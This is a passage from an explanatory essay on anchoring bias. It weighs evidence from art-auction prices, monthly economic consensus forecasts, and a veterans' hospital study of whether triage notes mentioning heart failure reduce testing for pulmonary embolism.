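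A more serious problem is that the equation works only if the model measures the market correctly. If several outstanding works happen to sell in one half-year, the model may attribute their high prices to a boom rather than to their quality. It will then predict too high a price for other paintings sold in that period and underestimate their hidden quality. Some of that quality will show up in b and look like anchoring. Beggs and Graddy acknowledge that their market index picks up some unobserved quality. In contemporary art, for example, the average price doubled in a half-year dominated by a single sale in November 1989.

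Tastes can also change. If demand for one artist holds up while the rest of the market falls, that artist's old prices are a better guide than the model. In one check, Beggs and Graddy let each artist's popularity vary from year to year and adjusted the previous prices for changes in the market. The anchoring effect was no longer significant. They cautiously suggest that buyers anchor on the actual figure from the last sale, not on its equivalent in today's market. But the check changed two things at once, so changing tastes could still explain part of the original result.

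The stronger effect for quick resales fits either explanation. Buyers may find a recent price more striking, but a recent price is also better evidence of what a painting is worth.

### Do forecasters lean towards last month's figure?

Every month, economists predict official figures such as retail sales and the number of new jobs. Financial markets often move sharply when the actual figures differ from the average prediction. Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, which appeared in a journal in 2009, tested whether these predictions stay too close to recent figures. They assumed that:

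forecast = (1 − k) × best prediction + k × recent figure

Here k is the weight on the anchor. Researchers cannot observe the best prediction, but they can observe the surprise, which is the actual figure minus the forecast. If forecasters are anchored, surprises should follow a pattern:

average surprise = g × (forecast − recent figure), where g = k ÷ (1 − k)

Suppose an index of consumer confidence was 100 last month and the best prediction for this month is 110. With a k of 0.4, economists will forecast 106, moving in the right direction but not far enough. The actual figure will average 110, so the surprise will average 4 points, or two-thirds of the 6 points by which the forecast differed from last month's figure.

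Campbell and Sharpe studied ten monthly economic series, with data from the 1990s to March 2006. They tested two anchors, the previous month's figure and the average of the previous three months, and focused on whichever fitted better. Eight of the ten series showed significant anchoring. The weight on the anchor was about 40 per cent for consumer confidence and 20 per cent for retail sales. Choosing the better of two anchors makes a significant result somewhat more likely, but eight out of ten would still be unlikely by chance.

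They also examined the yields on American government bonds from five minutes before each announcement to ten minutes after it. Yields responded to the unpredictable part of the surprise, but not detectably to the part that anchoring made predictable. Bond traders seem to have known that the forecasts were too cautious and allowed for it.

Campbell and Sharpe warn that the forecasters may not have been irrational. A forecaster might, for example, protect their reputation by staying close to what everyone already expects.

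An average forecast can also look anchored when no individual forecaster is. Suppose last month's figure was 100 and 30 forecasters each have separate, rather unreliable evidence about this month. Each sensibly settles halfway between 100 and what their own evidence suggests. If the evidence averages 110, the average forecast will be 105. But the errors in the 30 pieces of evidence largely cancel out, so the actual figure will probably be close to 110, and the average forecast will be too near last month's figure even though every forecaster used their evidence well.

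### Can anyone improve the forecasts?

If forecasts are predictably too cautious, correcting them should make them more accurate. *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts* (Hess and Orbe, 2011) tested this with 23 series. The original test suggested a significant bias in 18 of them, although in two of those the bias was opposite to anchoring.

Hess and Orbe then corrected each forecast using only data available at the time. The correction significantly improved the forecasts for just two series, reducing the typical error by about 8 per cent for consumer confidence and about 6 per cent for durable goods orders. It made the forecasts significantly worse for two others.

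This suggests that the bias has little practical importance, but it does not show that there is none. In Campbell and Sharpe's results, anchoring explained on average about 11 per cent of the variation in surprises. Even a perfect correction would then reduce the typical error by only about 6 per cent:

1 − √(1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.06

In practice, a correction has to rely on an estimate of the bias from past data, and those estimates were unstable. For consumer confidence, the estimate, g, varied between about −0.3 and 1.4 depending on which ten years Hess and Orbe used. A correction based on such an unreliable estimate can easily add as much error as it removes.

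Hess and Orbe go further and call the bias a statistical artifact. They argue that skill shows up as anchoring in the test, because forecasters use much more information than the past values of the series. The forecasters did better than statistical models based on those past values in all 23 series, significantly in 20. Hess and Orbe calculated that the extra information accounted for more than half of the apparent anchoring in 11 of the 16 series with a significant bias in the expected direction.

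However, using extra information well would not produce the pattern. If forecasters made full use of everything they knew, including last month's figure, their errors would be unrelated to both that figure and the forecast. In Hess and Orbe's formula, the part they attribute to extra information is positive only when forecasters respond too little to that information. Anchoring would produce this underreaction, but so would averaging sensible forecasters' predictions. Hess and Orbe's results are better evidence that the bias is hard to exploit than that it doesn't exist.

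Birz, Dutta and Yu (2015), in *Exceeding Expectations*, also found that past announcements predict forecasters' errors. They report that forecasts were too low overall. Anchoring on past figures would explain this only if the figures were generally rising.

### A triage note that mentions heart failure

Doctors in emergency departments often have to work out why a patient is short of breath. Two possible causes are heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, and a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal. A patient can have both, so doctors who know that a patient has heart failure may overlook an embolism.

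Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 visits to American veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who had come in short of breath. Before the doctor saw them, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit. The note mentioned heart failure in 4.1 per cent of cases and gave only a reason such as "shortness of breath" in the rest.

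The table compares the two groups after adjustment for recorded differences between the patients. The comparison is between visits to the same doctor.

| Result | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Had a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
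| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors were about a third less likely to test for an embolism when the note mentioned heart failure. That would be sensible if these patients were less likely to have one, and before adjustment there were good reasons to think so:

| Patients with | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| A heart rate above 100 | 13.7% | 21.2% |
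| Low oxygen in the blood | 7.1% | 12.7% |
| A recent cancer diagnosis | 12.8% | 16.0% |
| A previous clot in the lungs or deep veins | 11.1% | 12.6% |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 51.7% | 69.1% |
| A hospital stay for heart failure in the past year | 43.6% | 25.5% |

The first four are warning signs for an embolism, and all were less common when the note mentioned heart failure, so the nurses did not mention it at random. Ly and colleagues adjusted for everything in the table, but hospital records leave out much of what a doctor sees, such as swelling in both legs, which would point towards heart failure, or coughing up blood, which would suggest an embolism.

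The 30-day results help show whether the note, or anything else the doctors noticed, was a good reason to test less. If it was, fewer of these patients should have turned out to have an embolism, but the rates were almost the same. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 points higher, so the risk could have been about a fifth lower, but probably not a third lower.

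This still does not prove that the doctors made a mistake. They do not test in exact proportion to risk, and a slightly lower risk could take many patients below the point where a test seems worthwhile. The equal rates also do not show whether doctors tested too little when they saw the note or too much when they did not.

The delay in diagnosis affected few people. In the heart-failure group, 43 patients had an embolism diagnosed within 30 days, and doctors diagnosed two of them in the emergency department, compared with 231 of 1,081 in the other group. At the other group's rate, they would have diagnosed about nine of the 43 there, so the note may have delayed the diagnosis for roughly seven patients. Some of the embolisms may have developed after the visit. Ly and colleagues do not know whether the delays harmed anyone.

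The patients may also have caused the difference. Someone who thinks their heart failure has got worse will probably tell both the nurse and the doctor. The doctor may then be responding to the patient's account rather than the note, in which case changing what nurses write would achieve little. Ly and colleagues could not rule this out, but an experiment that randomly assigned the note's wording could.

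### Is a diagnosis an anchor?

In the hospital study, the anchor was the phrase "heart failure" and the outcome was whether doctors ordered a test. Neither is a number, so nobody can calculate an anchoring index, which requires a distance between a high and a low anchor. The finding that doctors ordered a third fewer tests therefore cannot be compared with the index of 0.49 for the house in Tucson.

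Medical researchers often use a broader definition of anchoring. AHRQ's PSNet, an American patient-safety website, defines it in its summary of the hospital study as the tendency to focus on an initial diagnosis despite later evidence against it. A number can anchor an estimate even when there is no later evidence to ignore. The clearest demonstrations of numerical anchoring also use irrelevant numbers, whereas an initial diagnosis is nearly always relevant.

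*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) separates anchoring from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. On this view, an anchor gives doctors a starting point for interpreting later information but does not fundamentally change which information they look for. Ly and colleagues found that doctors ordered more tests for heart failure and fewer for an embolism when the note mentioned heart failure. Because ordering tests is a way of looking for information, this result fits confirmation bias at least as well as anchoring.

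Probabilities could connect the two kinds of anchoring. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* defines medical anchoring as leaving a probability too close to its starting value after new evidence arrives. Suppose that a doctor thinks a patient has a 2 per cent chance of an embolism, then gets a test result that is five times as likely in people who have one. The rule for updating is:

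new odds = old odds × 5

The odds rise from 2:98 to 10:98, so the probability rises from 2 per cent to about 9 per cent. A doctor who moves only to 4 per cent has stayed too close to the initial 2 per cent. An experimenter could show doctors different triage notes and ask for these probabilities, so that the effect could be compared with other anchoring results. Hospital records list the tests doctors ordered but not their probability estimates.

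Other evidence on anchoring in medicine is much weaker. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025), a review of research on emergency care, found only three studies that reported anchoring. Two relied on interviews with doctors. The third examined patients who had to move to intensive care within 48 hours of being admitted to an ordinary ward, and found anchoring was the most prominent bias in cases where the diagnoses differed.

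Research that starts from wrong diagnoses can exaggerate how often doctors are anchored, because it leaves out those who stuck with a first diagnosis that was correct. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, anchoring was among the three biases that doctors reported most often, but people are poor judges of whether an anchor has influenced them.
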